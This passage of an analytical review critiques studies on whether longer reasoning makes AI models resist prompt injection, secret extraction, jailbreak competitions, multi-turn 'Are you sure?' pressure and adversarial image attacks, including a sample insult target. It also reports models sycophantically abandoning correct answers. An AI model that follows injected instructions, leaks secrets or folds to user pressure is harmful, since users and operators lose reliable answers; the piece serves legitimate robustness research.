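Each average number of attempts is based on only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of working, the standard error would be about 2 attempts at level 1 and 5 at level 5. The difference between those levels, 11.6 attempts, would then be about twice its standard error. That is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but the differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 are too small to distinguish from chance.

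The transfer results have a subtler problem, because the levels were not all tested on the same prompts. Levels 1 and 5 shared 60 prompts, but level 1 was also tested on the 20 that had beaten level 5, and level 5 on the 20 that had beaten level 1. If prompts that beat a long-reasoning model are generally stronger, level 1 had the harder test. The gap between 36% and 19% is about 14 prompts, so the 20 that differ could account for all of it, though only in an extreme case. Comparing the two levels on the shared 60 would remove the doubt, but Zaremba and colleagues report only the totals.

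Blinding and randomisation control well for the testers' expectations, unless the testers could guess the reasoning level from the waiting time. They cannot show whether the model got better at recognising harmful requests or just became more cautious. Fable 5's empty responses raised the same doubt.

Familiarity with the attacked inputs could also explain the gain. Zaremba and colleagues argue that extra compute helps a model apply its rules to inputs far from its training data, but they did not measure that distance. The o1 models had already learned to follow instructions and safety policies, and the maths prompts state the relevant rule. The results are therefore consistent with McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis that reasoning helps more when training has prepared the model for the attacked inputs. The evidence from images is even weaker, because extra compute raised accuracy on the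 clean photographs as well as the attacked ones.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Half a year later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly. When a model reached its budget, they cut it off and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

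When the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models. These results support the pattern Zaremba and colleagues found, including its main exception. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to prompts that told the models to resist, which longer reasoning gave them time to notice and follow. They used simple attacks, so their results do not show whether an attacker who adapted to the longer reasoning would do better. Stopping a model after 100 tokens may also put it in a state that did not occur in training, so some of the gain may be recovery from that interruption.

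They then ran the same kind of experiment but scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer, and the trend reversed. For R1-Qwen-14B, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew. Resistance to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across models.

Part of this follows from the definition. An attack counts as successful if forbidden text appears anywhere in the reasoning, and extending a text cannot remove what is already there. If every token has at least a probability p of being forbidden, whatever came before it, then the probability that a text of L tokens contains a forbidden one is at least

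1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.0001, the formula gives 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It assumes that the risk never drops below p, which may be false for a model that has already decided to refuse.

How much the reversal matters depends on the threat model. An attacker who can read the reasoning gets any secret key it contains, whatever the final answer says. Detailed harmful instructions in the reasoning are a real failure too. But someone who injects an instruction usually wants to change what the model does. A model might repeat the instruction while deciding to ignore it, and the measure could count that as a success for the attacker. Wu and colleagues regard the prompt-injection result as less worrying for this reason. Longer reasoning can therefore make the final answer safer and the full text less safe in the same run.

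Hiding the reasoning does not always help, because some models call tools while they reason. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools while reasoning. The share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no real tools, so the result demonstrates the risk more than it measures it.

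### Turning reasoning on and off

Tests with more determined attackers have given less consistent results. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning had a negligible effect on o3-mini. The paper calls the evidence on inference-time compute "inconclusive".

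Anthropic has since published comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, which it calls extended thinking. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was easier to attack with thinking on one outside benchmark. The attack success rate after 100 attempts was 21.7% with thinking and 14.8% without, whereas earlier Claude models had been harder to attack with thinking. The benchmark is kept secret, which prevents training on it, but Anthropic therefore had no access to the scenarios or the model's replies and could not find the cause. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, and the difference amounts to little more than one of them.

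The July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 gives larger differences. Anthropic tested agents against prompt injections in three settings. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| | Coding, thinking | Coding, no thinking | Computer use, thinking | Computer use, no thinking | Browser, thinking | Browser, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
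| Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 17.44 | 7.14 | 6.21 | 31.5 | 17.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 2.25 | 6.04 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 3.70 | 4.30 |

Thinking cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. The browser increase is unlikely to be noise, since at least one attack worked in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking and in 60 without. For Opus 5, thinking made little difference anywhere. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 mattered more than thinking did, reducing success rates by a factor of at least four in every column.

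The attacks also differed between settings. For coding, an automated attacker practised on earlier models and then used the same attacks on these ones, whereas for computer use it optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. The browser attacks came from professional testers. If an attack works best in the mode it was developed for, that explains some of the difference between the columns. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to optimise a separate attack for each mode and test each attack in both modes.

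### Pressure over several turns

The attacks so far mostly try to slip an instruction past the model, but a user can also keep disagreeing with a correct answer. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) put 700 multiple-choice questions to nine reasoning models and challenged their correct answers eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong answer. Eight of the nine held to their answers more consistently than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning, though the differences were small to moderate. The exception was Claude 4.5, which averaged 86% accuracy during the challenges, compared with 91% for GPT-4o.

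These models differ from GPT-4o in much more than reasoning, so the comparison cannot identify what caused the improvement. The nine models also differ greatly from each other. Claude 4.5 abandoned a correct answer at some point on 347 questions, while GPT-OSS did so on only 30.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) compared how three reasoning models and three non-reasoning models from the same companies judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the user contradicted the models, the share of reviews they called genuine rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 11.3 and 11.0 points. But one non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1, already called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, so its share could not rise much further. The other two non-reasoning models shifted by 14 and 15 points. The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. On average,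 19.4% of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. The study is therefore weak evidence that reasoning gives no protection.

A comparison within one model is more informative. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-32B and again challenged the model eight times. On the general-knowledge questions from their earlier study, it gave up correct answers 12.0% of the time with reasoning and 30.1% without. On a harder set, the rates were 17.5% and 37.1%. The weights and questions were the same, so reasoning very probably caused the difference, at least against these fixed challenges. An attacker who adapted to the model's replies might do better.

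Li and colleagues also read the model's reasoning from when it first gave in. In about half of these cases, the reasoning still reached the correct answer, but the model then stated a different one. When asked where tonsillar tissue is found and then "Are you sure?", the model worked out again that the answer was C but replied D. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86% of the labels for such cases and contradicted 1%. The researchers tried to repair the answers by making the model follow its own reasoning, but this did more harm than good because the reasoning also contained the wrong answer the user had suggested.

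One of the soft-token attacks on the o1 models had the same effect. The model's reasoning reached the correct solution to a maths problem, 259, and included a reminder to ignore the attacker's block, but the model answered 42. Longer reasoning is unlikely to stop an attack like this, since the reasoning was already correct.

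## What did placebo controls show about why reasoning helps?

Zaremba and colleagues found that the o1 models often resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, but their experiments did not establish why. To explain this, McDonald and colleagues hypothesise in their ICLR 2026 paper that defences based on inference-time compute "profit as the model's training data better reflects the attacked data's components".

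A model can learn the "components" separately. If it saw attacked images in one part of its training and learned to follow instructions in another, it may be able to combine the two, even if it never saw an attacked image together with an instruction to resist the attack. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. A model that never trained on attacked images lacks one of the components, so extra compute spent on the instruction should do little for it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that extra compute helps most when a model is already robust. McDonald and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer effect and abbreviate their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis to RICH. If they are right, the benefit of reasoning depends partly on how familiar the attacked inputs are to the model.

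### Three models with different training

They tested the hypothesis mainly on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. LLaVA's vision encoder, taken from CLIP, turns an image into lists of numbers, which its language model processes along with the user's text.

The original LLaVA had no adversarial training. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made the FARE version by adversarially training only the encoder, for two passes through ImageNet. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave Delta2 far more adversarial training. They trained a new encoder from scratch on attacked web images, using about 5.8 billion training samples, and then trained the combined model to predict the right words despite attacks.

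The last column gives accuracy in per cent on questions about photographs, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Model | Adversarial training | Largest budget in training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | – | 0 |
| FARE | Encoder only, brief | 2/255 | 23 |
| Delta2 | Encoder and combined model, extensive | 8/255 | 61 |

The first two accuracies come from Schlarmann and colleagues' paper and the third from Wang and colleagues'. Both groups used the same attack procedure but drew different samples of 500 questions. Small differences in accuracy would therefore mean little, but these differences are large.

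Delta2 also has a larger encoder than FARE, and the two encoders learned from different pictures and captions, so a difference between them could have causes other than exposure to attacks. Running the same tests on other existing models would hold most of these differences constant. Schlarmann and colleagues trained another FARE encoder in the same way with a budget of 4/255, and Wang and colleagues built several models around Delta2's encoder, with different amounts of adversarial training afterwards.

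None of the three models is a reasoning model. In the placebo experiments, McDonald and colleagues added compute by giving the models more text to process. An earlier version of their abstract describes "protracted reasoning" as not critical. Because the experimenters wrote the extra text, these experiments test whether helpful text protects a model, not whether a model under attack would write such text itself.

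### Starting the answer for the model

In one experiment, the models had to describe a photograph of baseball players. The experimenters had printed the insult "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore." on the photograph. The attacker used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to make the models output the same insult. In some runs, the prompt told the models to ignore any text in the image and describe only the rest.

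The experimenters also wrote the beginning of the model's answer, which accurately described the players and their blue jerseys. The model continued from there and could satisfy the whole request by stopping. In the placebo version, they replaced the description with the same number of random tokens.

The measure of robustness was the attacker's loss,

−log p(target | image, prompt, start of answer),

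where the target is the insult. PGD tries to lower this loss, so a high value means that the insult is still unlikely. The table gives the loss after 300 steps, averaged over two runs.

| | Description, no instruction | Description, with instruction | Random tokens, no instruction | Random tokens, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 | Attack succeeded | 6.2 | Attack succeeded |
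| FARE | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 12.4 | 21.1 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

On Delta2, the instruction raised the loss by 8.7 when the answer began with the description, but only by 1.0 when it began with random tokens. When the experimenters left out the start of the answer, the instruction had little effect on any of the models. So neither the instruction alone nor the length of the text that follows it protects Delta2. The benefit appeared only in the most robust model, when it was given the instruction and the answer had a meaningful start.

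FARE fits the hypothesis less well. The instruction raised its loss by 0.2 with the description and by 1.8 with random tokens, the reverse of the predicted order, but the runs varied enough that this could be chance. On Delta2 the two runs with the description gave almost identical results, but both used the same photograph, so their agreement doesn't show that the effect would appear on other images.

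McDonald and colleagues suggest that the effect occurs because the model is likely to stop once the description is complete and follows the instruction, which leaves less probability for the first word of the insult. If the loss is a sum over the target's tokens, a rise of 8.7 makes the insult about 6,000 times less likely. That could happen just because the probability of writing anything more fell from 60% to 0.01%.

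This mechanism would not require the model to understand the attacked photograph, since the text alone shows that the answer is finished. Random tokens don't look like a finished answer, so the placebo removes the cue to stop as well as the meaning. An accurate description that breaks off mid-sentence would help separate the two, because it keeps the meaning but removes the cue. Another useful placebo would be a complete description of a different photograph. If that worked as well as the real description, the model would not be checking the answer against the image.

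The experiment also gives the defender an advantage it would not have in practice. The attacker cannot affect the description, because the experimenters wrote it. A model that writes its own description has to do so with the attacked image as input.

### Repeating a helpful sentence

The other placebo experiment used pictures of a red ball, a speed-limit sign, an iPod and a sea urchin. The model had to name the object's colour, shape or texture in one word, and the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong word. The attacker's budget was 64/255, about a quarter of the full brightness range. McDonald and colleagues counted the PGD steps until the model gave the attacker's word, up to a limit of 100.

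The defence was an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the image, followed by a sentence such as "A red soccer ball sits in the grass." They repeated the sentence up to five times as a simple way to increase compute. In the placebo version, random tokens replaced the sentence. These are the average numbers of steps that the attack needed on Delta2:

| Repetitions | Helpful sentence | Random text |
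|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 39.7 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 56.4 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 61.1 | 27.5 |

The helpful sentence made the attack on Delta2 take more than four times as long. It made little difference in absolute terms on the other two models, raising the average from 5.2 to 8.5 steps on LLaVA and from 8.3 to 9.2 on FARE. McDonald and colleagues conclude that the benefit is "not caused by the presence of more tokens".

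That claim is too strong for Delta2, because the placebo, random text, also made the attack take more steps. With five repetitions, random text added 12 steps and the helpful sentence added 47, so random text reproduced about a quarter of the gain. With two repetitions it reproduced more than half, adding 22 steps compared with 39 for the helpful sentence.

Even these fractions are rough. The figures for the helpful sentence average 24 runs (four images, three properties and two repeats). The figures for random text come from two runs of a single attack, on the shape of the red ball. If that ball is easier or harder to attack than the other objects, the two columns are not comparable. The rise to 37.5 and the fall to 18.0 also suggest that the result depends heavily on which random tokens the model receives. A fair comparison would use all 24 cases and several random strings for each.

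Some of the placebo's gain may come from the instruction. The prompt with no repetitions has neither the instruction nor the sentence, so the change from the first row to the second adds both. That change accounts for 26 of the 47 steps gained with the helpful sentence and all 12 steps gained with five repetitions of random text. The experiment needs another condition, with the instruction but no text after it.

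### A sentence that contains the answer

Random text controls for the length of the helpful sentence, but not for the more important fact that the sentence states the right answer. When the attacker wants the model to call the ball gold, the prompt states that the ball is red and tells the model to believe the prompt. The model could therefore answer correctly without looking at the picture.

The result therefore does not show that extra compute helps a model see through an attack, because it is also consistent with a simpler explanation. The model gets information from both the image and the text, the attacker controls only the image, and repeating the correct text gives it more weight. Delta2 would benefit most because an attack within the budget changes its interpretation of the image least, so the text can still be enough to produce the correct answer.

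In the main version of the experiment, the question named the object, for example as a soccer ball. When the question said only "object", the attack on Delta2 with no repetitions needed 13.8 steps instead of 25.4. This is consistent with every hint in the text making the attack harder, since "soccer ball" already suggests a shape and a texture. But the standard errors are 2.8 and 7.8 steps, so the difference could be chance.

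More informative placebos would change one property of the sentence at a time. For the attack that tries to make the red ball "gold", an evaluator could repeat any of these:

| Repeated text | What a large rise in steps would suggest |
|---|---|
| "A soccer ball sits in the grass." | Relevant text helps even if it leaves out the colour |
| "A blue soccer ball sits in the grass." | The model copies its answer from the text |
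| "Look closely at the ball before you answer." | Attending to the image helps |
| "A boat crosses the harbour at noon." | Any fluent text helps |

The blue ball sentence is the most useful of these controls. If it delayed the attack as much as the true sentence does, the model would resist "gold" by answering "blue", which is also wrong. Measured resistance would rise while accuracy fell to zero.

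The instruction to look closely comes closest to what reasoning is supposed to do. A reasoning model has to produce the helpful sentence itself, from an image the attacker has changed. If the attack has made the ball look gold to the model, its reasoning may well begin with "The ball is gold", and repeating that would help the attacker.

### A late success is still a success

As Athalye and colleagues argued, a defence that only slows an attack does not make a model more robust. An image that fools the model at step 61 therefore lowers its robust accuracy just as much as one that fools it at step 14.

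A robust model and one with no robustness can even have the same average number of steps. Suppose every attack on one defence succeeds at step 61. On another defence, half of the attacks succeed at step 22 and half never succeed, so those count as 100 steps. Both defences average 61 steps, but the first has a robust accuracy of zero and the second may have one of up to 50%.

McDonald and colleagues seem to count failed attacks as taking 100 steps. Their average of 98.6 for Delta2 at a smaller budget is what 23 failures and one success at step 66 would give. For Delta2 with five repetitions, the standard error of 6.8 implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 33 steps, so some attacks probably succeeded early while others reached the limit. The share of attacks that had not yet succeeded at each step would show this directly, and the share at step 100 would measure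 robust accuracy.

Counting steps can also create a rich-get-richer pattern by arithmetic alone. Suppose that the model prefers the right answer by a margin m, and that each step of the attack reduces the margin by g. The attack then needs m/g steps. If helpful text adds c to the margin, the attack needs

(m + c)/g

steps, which is c/g more than before. On a robust model each step achieves little, so g is small and c/g is large, even if the text has exactly the same effect on every model. With m and c both equal to 10, a fragile model with g = 2 goes from 5 steps to 10, while a robust one with g = 0.5 goes from 20 to 40.

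McDonald and colleagues compare how much the number of steps rises with each repetition, and that comparison has this problem. Ratios are fairer, because (m + c)/m does not depend on g. Five repetitions multiplied the number of steps by 1.6 on LLaVA, 1.1 on FARE and 4.4 on Delta2. Delta2 still gains the most when measured by ratio, which supports the hypothesis. FARE gained less than LLaVA, contrary to the predicted order, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. McDonald and colleagues attribute FARE's small gain to the budget, which was 32 times the one used in its training.

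They also point to the attacked pictures. In a PGD attack meant to make Delta2 call a ball a "cube", the ball began to look like a cube, and more so when the prompt contained the defence. They take this as a sign that the defence forces the attacker to provide more convincing visual evidence. However, they show each picture when the attack succeeds, which happens later with the defence. The ball may look more like a cube simply because the attack ran longer. Comparing the pictures after equal numbers of steps would settle this.

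The attacker's loss can reveal a difference between two defences when every attack on both fails, but it has a different weakness, which is that the same loss can go with success or failure. If a target has ten tokens, each with a probability just above 50%, the summed loss is about 6.9, and a model that always chooses the most likely token will output the whole target. If the first token has a probability of 0.1% and the other nine are certain, the loss is also 6.9, but the attack fails. This matters for the baseball photograph, where the defence probably works mainly on the first token.

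#### When the attacker's cost matters

When the threat model limits the attacker's resources, the right measure of a defence is how many resources a successful attack takes. The people who attacked o1-preview needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest. On a live service, every attempt takes time, may cost money and could get the attacker's account blocked. A defence has worked if success takes more resources than the attacker has, even though a successful prompt still exists.

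The attacker runs PGD steps on a private copy of the model, where the defender can neither see nor limit them. Each step takes roughly as much computation as three one-word answers, so 47 extra steps take about as much as answering 140 questions. The attacker does this computation once for each image, while the defender has to process the repeated sentences with every question.

Extra work that any attacker could do once can still give protection if it grows much faster than the defender's work. In cryptography, adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. With the helpful sentence, the fifth repetition added 0.4 steps. The limit of 100 may hide some growth, but these results show no sign of that kind of doubling.

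### How strong was the attack?

The result for the baseball photograph depends on whether 300 steps of PGD came close to the lowest loss any allowed change could reach. McDonald and colleagues used a fixed step size of 0.1 but do not give its units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the step is larger than the whole budget of 16/255 (0.063) and is 40% of the 64/255 budget in the repetition experiment.

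When the step is larger than the budget, the projection keeps pulling pixels back within it. A pixel at the upper limit, 0.063 above its original value, moves down by 0.1 and lands 0.037 below the original. Another step down takes it to the lower limit, and a step up returns it to the upper limit. If the attack starts from the original image, nearly every pixel can then have only four values, 0.063 or 0.037 above or below the original, so the attack cannot make fine adjustments. The problem would be milder if the code works with the rescaled pixel values that CLIP takes as input, because a step of 0.1 would then be about 7/255, less than half of the smaller budget.

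A large first step is not a mistake in itself. Schlarmann and colleagues started some of their own attacks with a step as large as the budget, but they used APGD, the attack from AutoAttack that shrinks its step automatically.

The loss on Delta2 had almost stopped falling. Between steps 100 and 300 it fell from 13.5 to 12.4 without the instruction, and from 21.2 to 21.1 with it. A truly robust model would produce a flat loss, but so would an attack that keeps jumping between the same few values. McDonald and colleagues report no runs of these experiments with other step sizes, repeated restarts or a gradient-free attack. They ran each attack twice but averaged the two results, whereas an attacker would keep the better one.

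McDonald and colleagues also used few steps. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 when they tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, and they warn that a weaker attack can be misleading. With a budget of 2/255, their attack always succeeded on the undefended LLaVA. With 500 steps, it succeeded only 59.3% of the time, so it missed existing adversarial examples in about four cases out of ten. However, the insult that McDonald and colleagues used was the easiest of the six targets, and 500 steps were enough for it on all 25 images.

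Wang and colleagues ran a stronger attack on the same kind of target, which helps to interpret the results for Delta2 and FARE. They used 5,000 steps of APGD on ten ordinary photographs, with the same insult and the same budget of 16/255. The attack failed on all ten photographs with Delta2 and succeeded on eight with a FARE model trained at 4/255, twice the training budget of the one that McDonald and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues did not print the insult on the photographs or start the answer for the model, so the two experiments are not identical.

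This is good evidence that Delta2's resistance to the insult is real and needs no instruction. But it also means that the instruction had almost nothing to prevent. The attack on the baseball photograph failed on Delta2 with and without the instruction, so the rise in loss from 12.4 to 21.1 is not a gain in robust accuracy.

For FARE, by contrast, the 300-step PGD attack probably missed adversarial examples that existed. It failed in all four conditions, yet the stronger attack, with 5,000 steps, usually succeeded against a FARE model with more demanding training. FARE's losses of 7 to 9 may therefore reflect where the 300-step attack stopped, so they are weak evidence about whether the instruction would help FARE against a stronger attack.

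The repetition experiment raises a different doubt, because the attack on Delta2 often succeeded there. The extra steps it needed could mean that the helpful sentence pushed adversarial images farther from the original, or only that it made them harder to find. An evaluator could tell which by finding the smallest perturbation budget at which a long, well-tuned attack still succeeds. That budget should rise if the sentence protects the model and stay the same if it only slows the search. If it only slows the search, an attack that starts from an image already known to fool the model without the sentence may also need only a few more steps.

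## Can attack difficulty be separated from distance to the training data?

McDonald and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by shrinking the perturbation budget. A smaller budget keeps attacked images closer to ordinary photographs, so if extra compute helps more on inputs near the training data, it should help more at smaller budgets. But a smaller budget also makes the attack harder, which can produce the same result.

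### What a smaller budget changes

Every change that fits within a budget of 16/255 also fits within 64/255. The smaller budget lets each colour value move only a quarter as far, so for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it allows about one in 10¹⁸⁵⁰ of the images that the larger budget allows. The best attack at the smaller budget can therefore never beat the best attack at the larger one, and it will usually do worse, even if familiarity makes no difference.

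McDonald and colleagues partly allow for this. They ask whether repeating a helpful sentence delays the attack more at the small budget than at the large one, not just whether the attack takes longer at the small budget. But a harder search can also produce a larger delay at the small budget. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by a margin of 20, and helpful text raises this to 24. The attack can reduce the margin by at most 30 at the small budget and 120 at the large one, and each step achieves 2% of the remaining possible reduction.

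| | Steps without the text | Steps with the text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 55 | 80 | 1.45 |
| Large budget | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |

In this invented example, the text has the same effect on the model at both budgets, and familiarity plays no part. The text still adds 25 steps at the small budget and only 2 at the large one, because the attack slows down as it approaches the maximum the budget allows. Comparing ratios instead of steps has the same problem, since the ratio is also higher at the small budget.

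Adversarial training mixes the two explanations in another way. To make FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues trained a new encoder φ to minimise

max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder, x is a clean photograph and the maximum is over all attacked versions z within the budget. The new encoder should turn an attacked photograph into nearly the same numbers that the original encoder produced for the clean one. When this works, the attacker has little influence over what the language model receives. The language model also receives numbers like those from its training. The model becomes less vulnerable and the attacked inputs become more familiar through one and the same change, so FARE's success cannot show which of them matters.

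McDonald and colleagues also suggest a broader version of their hypothesis, in which the relevant match is between the model's representations of attacked data and of training data. This version is even harder to test, because a robust model's representation of an image barely changes under attack, so attacked data would be close to the training data almost by definition. A proper test needs a measure of closeness that does not come from the model being tested.

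Training on attacked images does not always improve robustness, however. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) took a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder and adversarially trained its language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder. The model got worse on both clean and attacked images, apparently because the fragile encoder distorted the attacked images before the language model received them. The same procedure improved accuracy under attack when they started from an encoder that already had large-scale adversarial training.

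### The budget test

McDonald and colleagues ran the budget test with both versions of the question, the one that named the object and the one that said only "object". The table shows the average number of PGD steps needed to break FARE, first without the instruction or the helpful sentence, then with the instruction and the sentence repeated five times.

| Question | Budget | Without text | Five repetitions | Steps added | Ratio |
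|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 | 8.4 | 1.45 |
| Names the object | 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.37 |
| Says "object" | 8/255 | 63.0 | 86.3 | 23.3 | 1.37 |
| Says "object" | 16/255 | 17.8 | 31.3 | 13.5 | 1.76 |
| Says "object" | 64/255 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 1.11 |

When the question named the object, the text added more than three times as many steps at the smaller budget as at the larger one, which McDonald and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis. But the text increased the number of steps by nearly the same ratio at both budgets. The averages at 16/255 also have standard errors of about 7 steps, so if the runs were independent, the gain of 8.4 steps would have a standard error of nearly 10. The runs used the same images with and without the text, so comparing them image by image might be more precise, but the paper gives only averages.

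The results for "object" are somewhat better evidence, since the ratio is clearly higher at 16/255 than at 64/255. But the difference between the two gains, 12.6 steps, is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The ratio at 8/255 is hard to interpret because the attacks stopped at 100 steps, so with a starting average of 63 it could not have exceeded 1.59.

LLaVA does not show the pattern. Five repetitions added 4.0 steps at 8/255, 3.1 at 16/255 and 3.3 at 64/255. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because LLaVA had no adversarial training and even the smallest attack may be unlike its training data. But the budget controls distance from an ordinary photograph, and on this explanation that is not the distance that matters.

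The benefit also did not grow much with repetition. In the "object" version at 16/255, the attack on FARE needed 33.0 steps after one repetition and 31.3 after five. The whole gain came with the first repetition, which also introduced the instruction. Random text with the same instruction gave no gain at this budget (27.0 steps without it and 25.0 with five repetitions), although that comparison covers a single attack on one picture. The content of the sentence probably matters, but the budget test gives little evidence about whether the amount of compute does.

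The attack may also have changed with the budget, because McDonald and colleagues report only one step size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the step is less than half of the largest budget but more than three times the smallest. The search therefore gets coarser as the budget shrinks, which could slow it down regardless of the model. Setting the step to a fixed fraction of the budget would avoid this. The attack still might not be equally good at every budget, since Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's miss rate can rise with the budget.

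FARE was trained with an attack budget of 2/255, so even the smallest of these budgets is four times as large. A test of nearness to the training data should include 2/255 itself. Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks at that budget still cut FARE's accuracy on questions about photographs by about half, from 71.7% to 34.9%. However, their attack targeted the whole model, while the training had used attacks on the encoder alone.

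### Two hundred fixed images

An evaluator can remove the effect of the attack search by testing the model on the same attacked images with and without extra reasoning. The attack is finished before the test begins, so extra reasoning cannot interfere with it.

Dong, Chen and colleagues made images of this kind in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023). They could not compute gradients on Bard, a commercial chatbot, so they attacked three public image encoders at once. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they pushed each encoder's embedding of the attacked image as far as possible from its embedding of the original. The attacked images made Bard misidentify the main object 22% of the time. They also fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time and ERNIE Bot 86% of the time. The tests used 100 images, and the repository *Attack Bard* (2023) contains 200.

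McDonald and colleagues gave their three models all 200 attacked images, along with the clean originals. Each question had 30 possible labels. In one condition, the model immediately answered with a number. In the other, it first described the image in detail, with up to 500 tokens for the whole reply. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the gap is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy.

| | Clean, at once | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, at once | Attacked, with reasoning | Gap, at once | Gap, with reasoning |
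|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Reasoning raised FARE's accuracy by 9.5 points on both attacked and clean images, and Delta2's by 11.0 points on attacked images and 10.5 on clean ones. It did not reduce the accuracy that either model lost to the attack, and could not have for Delta2, which lost none even without reasoning. Robust accuracy still rose because it counts correct answers under attack whatever their cause, and users benefit either way. But these results give no sign that reasoning countered the attack specifically. They fit the simpler explanation that reasoning made the models better at classifying images, which Taori and colleagues designed the effective robustness measure to rule out.

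LLaVA's gap widened by 6 points, and this contrast is what the hypothesis has to explain. A very simple model reproduces it. Suppose the attack ruins a share d of the images beyond recovery and has no effect on the rest. Then

attacked accuracy = (1 − d) × clean accuracy,

with or without reasoning. The answers given at once put d at 45% for LLaVA, 9% for FARE and zero for Delta2. Multiplying each model's clean accuracy with reasoning by 1 − d predicts attacked accuracies of 44.8%, 64.7% and 72.5%. The actual figures are 44.5%, 65.5% and 73.0%.

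On this account, reasoning helps all three models about equally on the images that survive, and the robust models gain more points because more of their images survive. This is a kind of rich-get-richer effect, consistent with McDonald and colleagues' claim that robust encoders make reasoning more worthwhile. But this account doesn't require the models to combine what they learned in different parts of training, or to follow an instruction to resist the attack. Two conditions per model make for a weak test, and a more complicated account might fit just as well.

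McDonald and colleagues have some direct evidence that attacks can ruin images in this way. They had each model describe the pictures, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick a label from the description alone, with either a little reasoning or a lot. LLaVA described an attacked picture of an American coot, which is a black water bird, as an abstract image of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" both times. Extra reasoning did not raise Claude's overall accuracy on LLaVA's descriptions of attacked images. Delta2 described the same bird as black and possibly a duck, and Claude got the right answer when it reasoned for longer. Claude failed on LLaVA's description because the description lacked the information it needed. Unfamiliar pixels cannot explain that failure, since Claude never received the attacked image.

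Fixed images are not equally hard for every model. One of the three encoders that Dong and colleagues attacked was a CLIP model, and so is LLaVA's encoder. The choice of encoders affects how well an attack works. In a test on 20 pictures, attacks computed on a single encoder fooled Bard at most once, while attacks on all three fooled it four times. LLaVA's accuracy may therefore be low partly because its encoder resembles one that the attacker used. FARE's encoder also began as CLIP but has changed since, and Delta2's was trained separately from the start. This problem affects a comparison of LLaVA with Delta2, but not a comparison of one model with and without reasoning.

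#### Significant and non-significant results

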